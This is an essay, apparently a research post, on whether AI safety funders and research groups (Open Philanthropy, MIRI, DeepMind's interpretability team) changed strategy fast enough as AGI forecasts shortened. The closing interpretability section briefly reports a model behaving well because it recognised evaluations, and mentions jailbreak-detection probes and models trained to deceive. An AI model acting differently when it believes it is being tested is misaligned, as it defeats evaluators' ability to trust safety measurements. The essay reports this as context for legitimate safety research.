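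The studies are based on case histories of firms, and König and colleagues built their revised theory from the same kind of material, so it needs a fresh test. Firms also have a profit motive that nonprofits lack. But newspapers are more like AI safety groups than the scientists or charities are in that they acted partly on a forecast. When many of them rushed onto the internet in the late 1990s, most were still making good money from print. They could see the technology, but much of the damage was still to come. They believed the forecast enough to pay for a response, but they did not change how they worked.

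### Closing a programme after a bad result

Some organizations do stop. Evidence Action, a charity that runs health and anti-poverty programmes in Africa and Asia, used to offer small loans to poor families in rural Bangladesh so that one member could travel to a city and find work in the hungry months before the harvest. The programme, No Lean Season, grew out of a 2008 randomized experiment in which offering households about the price of a bus ticket led 22% of them to send someone, and those families ate better as a result. By late 2017 GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors based on such evidence, had named the programme one of its top charities.

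A larger trial during the 2017 season then found no clear effect on migration or income. Evidence Action stopped seeking new money for the programme, GiveWell took it off the list in late 2018, and Evidence Action closed it in June 2019, partly because of the poor results. The charity had also ended its relationship with the local organization that delivered the loans, so continuing would have meant rebuilding the programme with someone else. That made stopping easier, and it is hard to say whether Evidence Action would have closed the programme because of the poor results alone.

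Still, Evidence Action did not face several of the usual obstacles to changing course. Closing this programme did not threaten its survival or most of its jobs, because it had other, larger programmes, including one that treats children for parasitic worms. Its name and reputation rested on following evidence, so continuing after a failed trial would have broken with its identity more than stopping did. Its best-known recommender judged programmes by the same standard, which made openly reporting a bad result less damaging than trying to explain it away. The trial also measured whether people migrated and earned more, which was the whole justification for the loans, so the charity could not defend the programme by pointing to how many loans it had made.

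An AI safety group can copy some of this by running more than one programme, so that it can close one without shutting down, and by telling donors from the start that it will follow its forecasts. A large funder can adapt even more easily, because it can end one line of grants and keep its staff. But no group can copy the trial, because nobody can randomly assign some worlds to have more trained safety researchers and then compare what happens when AGI arrives.

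Evidence Action also kept going after its first bad result. It suspected problems with how it had delivered the loans and spent another season trying to correct them, which was sensible, because one disappointing trial can have many causes. It closed the program about a year and a half after the end of the 2017 season. That is quick for a charity working against seasonal hunger, which returns every year, but the same delay would use up half the remaining time of a group that expects AGI in three years.

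## What AI safety leaders say they want and what gets funded

People in AI safety have no trial like Evidence Action's, so they have to judge where money and time would do the most good. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked guests for their views on this. A gap between the work leaders want and the work funders pay for could mean the field has kept to an old strategy, but it could also have other explanations. The field's largest funder has also described where it thinks it moved too slowly.

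### The leaders' survey

The published results cover the 59 guests who agreed to share their answers. The organizers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers use it. The median guest thought AGI was 50% likely by 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Forty-eight guests also gave a year for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030. The 2033 date is not directly comparable with the forecasts for an automated coder, because the definition covers builders and barbers as well as programmers. One guest would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

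Timelines like these rule out only some slow work. For example, a programme that places experienced engineers within two years would still leave them about five years to contribute.

The guests could choose up to three of 14 kinds of work as most in need of significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by about nine of the 58 people who answered (15%).

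In a separate question, the guests scored each risk from −2 (the field should spend much less on it) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, averaged +0.78. Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems take control themselves, averaged −0.14. But guests whose date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards spending less.

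This split complicates the idea that the field is stuck on old work, because misaligned AI is its traditional concern and the people with the shortest timelines wanted more effort on it. The survey compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how one person's priorities change when their timeline shortens. If the same pattern held, though, a leader whose timeline moved from 2036 to 2030 would have more reason to continue this part of the old agenda, even if she might want to change the method. One guest, for example, wanted much more work on slowing or pausing AI, an advocacy-based response to misaligned AI.

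When the organizers published the results, one critic argued that the guests had been chosen partly for a shared outlook, which the critic guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another listed five schools of thought outside that outlook, including PauseAI's supporters and academic machine learning researchers. A guest replied that about half of the five had decent representation. A broader sample could have moved the results either way, since PauseAI's supporters would probably have chosen advocacy and the academics might have chosen technical research.

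The first critic also pointed out that the organizers had recommended memos arguing for more work on AI-enabled takeover. An organizer, who did not have full data, answered that guests' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many guests had probably completed the survey before reading them. Any effect of the memos should have been largest on the score for AI-enabled takeover, so they are a less obvious explanation for the low ranking of technical research.

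The third objection is that the question about risks was ambiguous. Some guests may have imagined the whole field growing and asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, so more for one risk meant less for another. That confusion could account for the average of −0.14 for misaligned AI. With 59 answers, the average would have been about zero if eight people had each answered one step higher.

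### Why wanting more of something does not prove inertia

A leader who wants the next dollar to go to advocacy may still think that past spending was exactly right. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger (2024), chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained that the organization usually assumed logarithmic returns where it had no clear data. On this assumption, doubling the money in a field halves the good that one more dollar does there.

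Suppose a field divides its money in the best possible way, with $90 million for technical research and $10 million for advocacy, so that the last dollar does equally well in both. Then a donor doubles the technical budget to $180 million. The next dollar now does twice as much good in advocacy as in technical research, so every well-informed leader should say that advocacy needs more. But the best division of the new $190 million total is $171 million for technical research and $19 million for advocacy. Technical research should still get nine times as much money as advocacy, even though nobody in a survey would choose it as the area that needs more.

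Shortly before the summit, Coefficient Giving increased its grants for technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Some guests may have passed over technical research because a funder had just responded to the need for it. In that case, its low ranking would be a sign that the field had adapted.

Guests could choose at most three of the 14 options, which also makes the ranking hard to interpret. If every guest had ranked technical research fourth in urgency, nobody would have chosen it. One guest said that all the risks deserved much more support and that the answers mostly reflected which ones seemed neglected.

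A single survey also doesn't show that anyone's timeline has shortened, which has to happen before keeping an old strategy counts as inertia. The closest earlier comparison is *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts reached no consensus on the field's mistakes, but some said that it had historically ignored policy, and some that it had advocated an unhelpful pause in AI development. The interviews show that the wish for more policy work is at least two years older than the survey, but McLean chose a different and much smaller group, so comparing the two can't show how opinion changed.

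### Where the staff and the money go

The best staffing figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimated in September 2025 the number of full-time staff at each organization its author could find. The table combines lists from that analysis with the only funding amount Coefficient Giving has published for any of these kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Full-time staff, September 2025 | Coefficient Giving's grants, 2025 | Coefficient Giving's grants, 2026 |
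|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 620 | $157 million | no separate figure |
| Policy, governance and other non-technical work | about 410 | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Advocacy | about 80 | no separate figure | no separate figure |

Advocates made up only about 7% of the total, although advocacy was the kind of work leaders most wanted to expand. Still, the field as a whole had already shifted toward non-technical work. In 2022, the same author estimated that there were 300 technical staff and 100 others, so the non-technical share rose from 25% to about 44% in three years. Government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union account for part of this increase, but without their staff the 2025 share was still about 41%.

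But the count is rough. A reader who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks in question. Another said many academics work on AI safety without calling it that, so the count misses them. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. The "advocacy" label is also loose, since it includes the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Some of the growth since 2022 may come from a more thorough search.

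The data on funding are worse. The rows of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three quarters of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 total. The bulletin does not divide the money between technical research, policy and advocacy. Its 2026 figure for the OpenAI Foundation, $250 million, is an estimate, and the foundation's programme also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

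Other sources do not fill the gap. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave $34 million, or 86% of its total, to AI work. But it groups grants by cause, such as AI or biosecurity, so a group that lobbies for liability laws and a group that studies neural networks both count as AI. Tallinn's stated priorities include several ways of restricting AI, which suggests that a good part of the money supports policy work, but the exact share is unclear.

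Coefficient Giving has published a broader figure that combines technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and supporting people for the field). *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to these in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Subtracting the $351 million from the bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving would not give a reliable figure for policy, because the bulletin added up public grants from two of the funder's programmes, while the funder counted its own commitments.

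Even perfect spending figures could be misleading, because a technical group may spend millions of dollars on computing power, whereas an advocacy group mostly pays salaries. If both grew by ten people, the technical group's budget could rise much more, and a chart of spending would appear to show the field moving away from advocacy. Whether funders give advocacy too little is a separate dispute, and the answer depends on what advocacy achieves as well as what it costs.

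### A funder that called itself too slow

Open Philanthropy's own account of its spending is better evidence of inertia than these totals. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, that this rate was "too slow", and that it was now catching up. He attributed the delay mainly to difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved. He thought it had then failed to notice quickly enough how progress in AI was changing what new grants could achieve.

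Beliefs had changed mainly about what research could achieve, and only partly about when AGI would arrive. More capable AI systems let researchers test predictions that had been theoretical and try out countermeasures. This would have been a reason to spend more even for a funder that still expected AGI in 2050. Berger mentioned that timelines seemed to have shortened, but did not say that Open Philanthropy had ignored its own forecast. The case therefore meets the first condition for inertia only loosely.

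Concern about short timelines may have contributed to the delay. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. This left the technical grants without their manager. Open Philanthropy looked outside for a senior replacement with technical safety experience, failed to find one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro late that year.

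The disappointment with past grants fits the hot stove effect better than sunk cost. Open Philanthropy had supported AI safety since 2015, so it had plenty of past spending to justify. A funder trying to rescue that investment would have put more into technical research after poor results, as Staw's students did with the product line they had chosen. Open Philanthropy held back, and the low opinion it formed of the research from early grants seems to have lasted after better AI systems made the research more productive.

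But it did not avoid the work completely. Its technical team spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do, perhaps half of the technical spending for 2024. This resembles Denrell's milder case, in which a low opinion improves slowly. The early disappointment may also have been justified. If the first grants bought little because the AI systems of the time were too weak to study, a low budget was right until the systems improved, and keeping it low after that was a mistake that lasted a year or two at most.

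Open Philanthropy has also shown that it can abandon something expensive. It helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was promising huge sums to the field. After FTX collapsed in 2022, the purchase no longer met Open Philanthropy's standard, and it asked the owner to sell. The two sides had agreed in advance that it would do this if the venue proved poor value. Their agreement resembled the minimum targets that helped people stop in Simonson and Staw's experiment. One case can't show that the funder is immune to sunk costs, but it gives no sign that the funder is generally unwilling to write off old spending.

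### How much of the delay was staffing

Berger's other reason was hiring, a problem he had raised a year earlier, in March 2024. He reported then that between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, mainly from AI and pandemics, had grown more than sevenfold while the staff running those programmes had doubled. Each person was therefore responsible for at least three and a half times as much money. He thought the organization's careful, intense hiring process had served it well in many respects but had made it too slow. The process had become what Leonard-Barton calls a core rigidity.

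A shortage of a few grantmakers could account for a large shortfall in grants. *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI staff in May 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, one to four new grantmakers could direct $111 million in a year, which is how much technical grants rose between 2024 and 2025. Grants were larger in 2026, so a new grantmaker would probably have directed less money in 2024.

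One commenter doubted that staffing could explain so much. He had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to investigate applicants and distributes millions of dollars on their advice. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He argued that either such short investigations are good enough to find these organizations, in which case Coefficient Giving could do the same, or they aren't, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund might be doing harm.

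A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that a good organization may still want money because it is seeking other donors so as not to depend on one, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because it is waiting for an investigation that nobody has had time to do. Most of the new staff's time would go into planning and finding founders for organizations that did not yet exist, which takes far longer than assessing an application. This explains why more staff would help, but not entirely why the existing staff could not approve more straightforward grants sooner.

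The funder's later changes suggest that some of them could have. In 2025 it simplified approval for a large set of technical grants. Later it shortened its investigations more widely, and a typical grant now needs only one person besides the main investigator to agree. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Good applicants were still scarce, but part of the shortage of staff time came from the funder's own procedures, which it could change.

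Open Philanthropy might have had good reasons for those procedures. After FTX collapsed, it raised its standard for grants on catastrophic risks, partly to avoid the careless spending it associated with the FTX period. In March 2024 it planned to keep the higher standard and roughly double this spending over the next few years if it could find enough good projects. Berger does not list the higher standard among the reasons for the slow pace of 2024, but a funder trying not to waste money will also reject more doubtful projects that would have succeeded.

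The same funder was also slow to act on lead poisoning, where AI timelines were irrelevant. It had considered working on the problem since 2019 and received a report it had commissioned in 2021, but took about two and a half more years to begin in earnest, making three grants in the meantime. Berger wrote that each decision to wait for more information had seemed reasonable, but that together they caused a "painfully long delay". The funder had no old lead programme to defend and no lead specialists whose jobs were at risk. Some of its slowness on AI may therefore have come from ordinary caution rather than attachment to an old strategy.

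On information security, Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had recognized early the importance of stopping thieves from copying AI models, but that nobody on the staff had clearly been in charge of this work in recent years. A group could have the right beliefs and enough money and still do little because nobody is assigned the task. Open Philanthropy didn't need a new forecast to see the problem, so this isn't a failure to respond to a shorter timeline. Staff identity and donor expectations don't explain it well either.

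Berger was also in a fairly good position to admit all this. He had spent most of his career at the organization on global health, had at first been sceptical of its AI work, and became sole chief executive in July 2023. By March 2025, only he and Emily Oehlsen remained from the previous year's leadership team. That fits the theory that newcomers find it easier to criticize an old strategy. But he was in charge throughout 2024 and described his failure to object to the Wytham Abbey grant as a personal mistake, so he was criticizing himself as well as his predecessors. An organization's explanation of its own delay is still weak evidence, because it can choose which reasons to publish, and difficulty hiring enough good people is a less embarrassing reason than most.

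### Spending since the admission

When Open Philanthropy published the admission, it had an open request for technical research proposals and planned to give at least $40 million within a few months. It committed $157 million to technical safety in 2025, almost four times that amount, across more than 200 grants. The total includes grants made outside the request, but it does show that Open Philanthropy was serious about its promise to catch up. The new grants may not all have been good, and equally good projects may not have been available a year earlier.

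In March 2025, Berger called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures, the foundation supplying most of the money, to spend significantly faster. In a letter a year later, Coefficient Giving described Good Ventures as eager to accelerate its giving, but didn't say whether its advice had prompted this. It also warned that AI grants might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might do more good by building organizations that could use larger sums in 2027 and 2028.

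Spending did rise dramatically. By May, the AI staff expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures that year. In August alone, the funder committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The published accounts don't establish whether the staff persuaded Good Ventures to spend faster or the reverse, which matters for the donor explanation. If Good Ventures was already eager to spend more, its expectations did not hold the staff back in 2026, though they could have done so earlier.

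Shorter timelines are only one reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be large enough to use their money. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that much of this money would come from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. The funder is also spending faster outside AI, which suggests that shorter timelines don't explain the whole increase in AI grants. It has raised its 2026 commitment to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, and attributes this one-off increase to the donations it expects in future.

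Much of the money in 2026 is going to the kind of work that the summit's guests ranked tenth. The funder's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. The funder gave less than that to all technical safety work in 2025. It has also recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. It hired Caleb Watney to lead its policy work in Washington, so that work is growing too, but it has not published by how much.

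This looks more like a disagreement than inertia, because Berger and the summit guests could both be responding promptly to the same events. Berger had reason to favour technical research in early 2025, since politicians had lost interest in AI safety during 2024, a well-organized lobby had formed against regulation, and technical research was producing more useful results. A guest at the summit could accept all of that and still conclude that advocates needed more money to fight back.

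Coefficient Giving set up a team under Claire Zabel to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. It thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if timelines were long. It has changed the size and speed of its grants much more than its main line of work. It renamed its AI programme Navigating Transformative AI in October 2025, but its *AI Program Update* (2025) said the vast majority of funding was still meant to reduce catastrophic risks.

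Hiring is still the main limit on the funder's work, two and a half years after Berger first wrote that it had been too slow. In May 2026 the AI teams extended a deadline because too few people had applied, and they said they often hire fewer people than planned. They had also closed one request for proposals so staff could work on starting new organizations, though they would have preferred to do both.

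## Two research groups that gave up their main line of work

Coefficient Giving changed the pace of its grants more than their purpose. Two research groups have gone further and dropped the work they were best known for: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, and a team at Google DeepMind that studies what happens inside AI models. Both have explained their reasons at length, and disappointing research results seem to have mattered more for both than a new forecast.

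### MIRI's strategies since 2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that he had been completely wrong about this, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. MIRI (2024) recounts the changes since then in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*:

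| Period | Main line of work |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, and help for the young alignment field |
| 2017–2020 | Engineering-heavy alignment research |
| 2021–2022 | A search for more promising plans |
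| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

In its engineering-heavy programme, MIRI looked for a new way of building AI that would let people follow its thinking. Today's systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the system performs well, and nobody fully understands the result. MIRI kept most of the programme's work private, so outsiders can't judge how far it got.

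In late 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Nate Soares, then its executive director, as writing that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory behind the project. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others explored new ideas. MIRI acknowledged that the rescue attempt would leave less time to look for something better.

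MIRI partly credited the pandemic for its decision to end the 2017 programme. Many of its researchers had left the Berkeley office to live and work together in quieter places, where they felt they tested ideas faster and changed direction more often. MIRI called ending the programme the biggest of these changes. An interruption to a group's routines may give its members a chance to reconsider them, but MIRI had no similar team that stayed in the office for comparison.

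### What part timelines played

Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be. He did not write that AGI now looked closer. A group can conclude that its research won't be finished in time even if its AGI forecast stays the same. For example, a group might have expected in 2017 that its research would take 10 years and AGI would take 20. If three years of work convince the group that it needs another 30, it should look for something else, even though it still expects AGI in 2037.

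By the time of the 2024 update, MIRI's new main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communication would support that goal, and research would probably come after both. MIRI wrote that it "already had short timelines" before 2023. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median estimate was 9 years away and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. MIRI also wrote that AGI no longer seemed likely to be 30 or more years away, so its timeline had presumably shortened, but it did not say when.

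Three developments in 2023 changed MIRI's mind. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that dangerous AGI would need few new algorithms. The public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Well-known AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies also began to warn about that risk publicly. Yudkowsky's March article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum that December, which Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

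MIRI's decisions to leave the 2017 programme and to take up policy were therefore separate. Time pressure contributed to the first, because the research looked too slow for the years that remained. The second depended mainly on whether anyone would listen. MIRI would have had little reason to approach indifferent policymakers even if AGI had come to seem closer, and once they were interested, most of its stated reasons would have applied even if its forecast had not changed. MIRI therefore only loosely meets the first condition for inertia, a changed belief about timelines.

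### Two years without a plan

From the end of 2020 to early 2023, MIRI had given up its main programme but had not chosen another. It gave small-scale support to its theorists and to what was left of the 2017 research, debated with other researchers, wrote up its views and helped set up a shared workspace for other groups. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to the end-of-year report it published in 2024. If MIRI had been escalating its commitment, it would have spent more on the failing work or at least kept it going at full size.

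These two years count as inertia only if MIRI knew of something better to do, and by its own account it didn't. In 2020 it was as pessimistic about other people's alignment research as about its own, so it had no reason to switch to theirs. It also thought technical research, though slow, offered more hope than an international halt, which would be very hard to achieve. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

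However, MIRI had done little to test its low opinion of public outreach. It had spoken mostly to people who might do technical work, and the friendly reception in 2023 surprised it. MIRI seems to have avoided addressing a mass audience without having tried it much. This differs slightly from the hot stove effect, in which a learner tries something, gets a bad result and avoids it afterwards. An article for a general magazine in 2021 would have taken a few weeks and produced some evidence.

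That evidence could have been misleading too. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave readers who used it a reason to care about advanced AI that readers in 2021 lacked. After a weak response in 2021, MIRI might have given up on the public just before people became interested.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that MIRI had no alternative it believed in, though a wider search might have found one sooner. The two-year delay was significant because it took up roughly a sixth of the time that had remained at the end of 2020, given the researchers' median forecast in 2023 that AGI would arrive in about 2032.

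### What could have held MIRI back

MIRI had tried to guard against the influence of identity. Its 2024 update cites the maxim "keep your identity small" and adds that if a typical MIRI belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, the organization should drop it. The table of its past strategies suggests that MIRI is sincere about this. But a group can also identify with a worldview, which it may keep however often its work changes. Since it turned to alignment, MIRI has believed that the problem is hard and that failing to solve it would be disastrous.

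One reader of the update worried that this view had led MIRI to give up on research too early. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them had started from similar assumptions. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time, and progress came quickly once Einstein abandoned that idea. If alignment is like this, MIRI's failures show that its own approach was wrong, but they are weaker evidence about whether anyone else could succeed in time.

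MIRI's mission statement did not prevent it from changing strategy. Roko, an Effective Altruism Forum user who asked in 2024 what MIRI was doing, quoted the version in its tax filings. MIRI's stated purpose is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. The listed activities include research, raising awareness and advising leaders, which cover both the old strategy and the new one. The statement also allows MIRI to build such an intelligence itself if necessary.

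Expertise was a more serious problem. Readers of MIRI's announcement pointed out that it had probably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and asked whether they could do policy work. MIRI responded largely by hiring others. In an early 2024 newsletter, Stewart, himself a new communications hire, reported two senior appointments, one to manage research and one to manage communications. MIRI was also starting a team for the technical side of AI regulation, with two people at first and a target of five to eight by the end of the year.

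Lisa Thiergart, the new research manager, disagreed with the overall strategy in a footnote to the 2024 update. She accepted a short-term push on policy and communication, but thought research was what MIRI could do best in the longer run. She wanted more experimental work and more research that could support safety standards. She expected MIRI to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

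As a research manager, Thiergart may have had a personal interest in arguing for research, but she had only recently joined MIRI and had no share in the failed programme, and much of the research she proposed would have been new to MIRI. Her argument did not stop MIRI from changing its strategy, but her expertise seems to have influenced the new one. MIRI made her one of the first two members of its governance team, whose planned work included studying safety standards.

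MIRI's leaders do not fit the theory that established managers protect their reputations by changing course too little. Soares and Yudkowsky had been enthusiastic about the 2017 programme and declared it a failure themselves. Nor did MIRI need an outsider with no past decisions to defend. It changed its chief executive around the time it turned to policy, but the new one, Bourgon, had been its chief operating officer, Soares became president and Yudkowsky stayed.

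Admitting failure also earned MIRI some respect. One reader of its announcement praised the "impressive epistemic humility" of putting policy ahead of research. Another expected the change to do harm because MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would discourage people from technical work. Both commented on a forum whose users value changing one's mind, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a government official or a more distant donor would react.

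### Money, and a quiet year

MIRI's donors do not seem to have kept it on its old strategy either. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of its income that year. MIRI thanked its donors in the post where it declared the programme a failure, and postponed its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans. Four years later, it still did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research would pay for policy and communication.

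MIRI could accept this uncertainty because it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. A group with three months of savings would have had to ask its donors before changing course, and one hesitant reply might have stopped it. MIRI's experience shows that a group with large reserves can put off finding out what its donors expect, but it doesn't show that those expectations are harmless.

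Answering Roko's question, a member of MIRI's communications staff said the work of changing strategy was "a lot of why 2024 looked quieter" than the year before. The staff member also said that MIRI's status as a 501(c)(3) charity limits its work in Washington. When a reader complained that MIRI's end-of-year report contained barely any details of what the group had done, MIRI replied that hiring, starting teams, moving to a larger office and preparing long projects had taken up much of its energy.

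This is the group equivalent of the pivot penalty that individual researchers face, and for MIRI it was mostly lost time. A group that waits for certainty before it changes course will have to build its new teams in the years when it most needs their work.

One of the long projects was a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Later that year, MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019. A reader commenting on the fundraiser post (MIRI, 2025) said that many other organizations had also changed course after finding that a strategy was failing, and asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over its alternatives. Without new donations, MIRI's planned spending would have used up its 2024 reserves around the start of 2027. Donors could therefore have little influence over whether MIRI changed its strategy, but by late 2026 they had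 much more influence over how large the new work could be.

MIRI may find its next change of strategy harder than the last. In the comments on the 2024 update, one reader feared that if MIRI told the public that alignment is extremely difficult, and alignment research then appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose too much credibility to switch to another message. This could happen even if the progress were not real, as long as most people could not tell. The title of a widely advertised book is also much harder to take back than a private research programme, which can fail without the public noticing.

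### What a sparse autoencoder does

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had no donors to satisfy. For several years it aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, working out what each part does.

The team spent much of 2024 on a method called the sparse autoencoder. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, since the model spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns a large dictionary of patterns in these lists. It describes each list using only a few entries from the dictionary, then approximately rebuilds the original numbers from those entries. Researchers hoped each entry would correspond to a concept the model uses, such as danger or a question mark.

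In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether these dictionaries were useful for detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each of the model's raw activations. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar set included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to find synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

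The team expected the dictionary to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training examples. But given one harmful and one harmless unfamiliar prompt, the linear probe would rate the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. A detector that used a single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

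The researchers then looked for ways the test might have been unfair to the dictionary. They gave the autoencoders extra training on chat conversations, since the original ones had seen none of the model's own replies, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the numbers the autoencoder had rebuilt, and it did worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder was evidently losing some of the information needed for the task.

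The dictionary did help in one way, by showing the team that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A detector could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. The team removed this clue, which also helped the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study co-written by members of the DeepMind team, found that simpler methods could also spot such problems.

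Smith and colleagues thought these results alone did not justify changing direction. But the method had also performed disappointingly in other projects, both at removing knowledge from a model and at steering its behaviour, and clear successes were rare. This persuaded them to stop prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and turn to other work, including the study of models deliberately trained to deceive. They kept using the method to explore puzzling behaviour, and wrote that they might return to it if someone solved its main problems.

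### From one method to the whole goal

The larger change came that December, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team would now choose problems that matter for making AGI go well, and measure its progress with tasks that can already be tested on today's models. This was a pivot, since the team said the new work was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it didn't much care about the label.

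In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), gave an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero, because the model had become better at noticing tests and behaved well in them. Researchers found a pattern linked to this awareness by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the pattern, misbehaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this simple subtraction.

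The team's reasons resemble those that Open Philanthropy gave for spending more on technical research. AI models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying, such as scheming or recognizing that they are being tested. The team was also disappointed by progress on its old goal, and many existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools.

Timelines were a supporting reason for the change. Google DeepMind wanted its work to pay off within about ten years. It also took seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive in two to five years, so it especially valued work that could help by then. Its other argument was that research with quick feedback makes faster progress, which would be true even if AGI were 20 years away. It considered either argument alone enough to justify some of the new approach. It did not report that its forecast had changed,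 so the case doesn't clearly meet the first condition for inertia.

The team did think it had been slow. Researchers had judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the activations and how few dictionary entries they needed. Both measures kept improving, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered. The team called its choice of measures a significant tactical error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study, supports this criticism. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

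A training group that judges itself by its number of graduates can make the same mistake. The DeepMind team found its problem by asking what its method could do that one needing fewer resources could not. A training group could ask how many of last year's graduates have already produced something a safety team uses.

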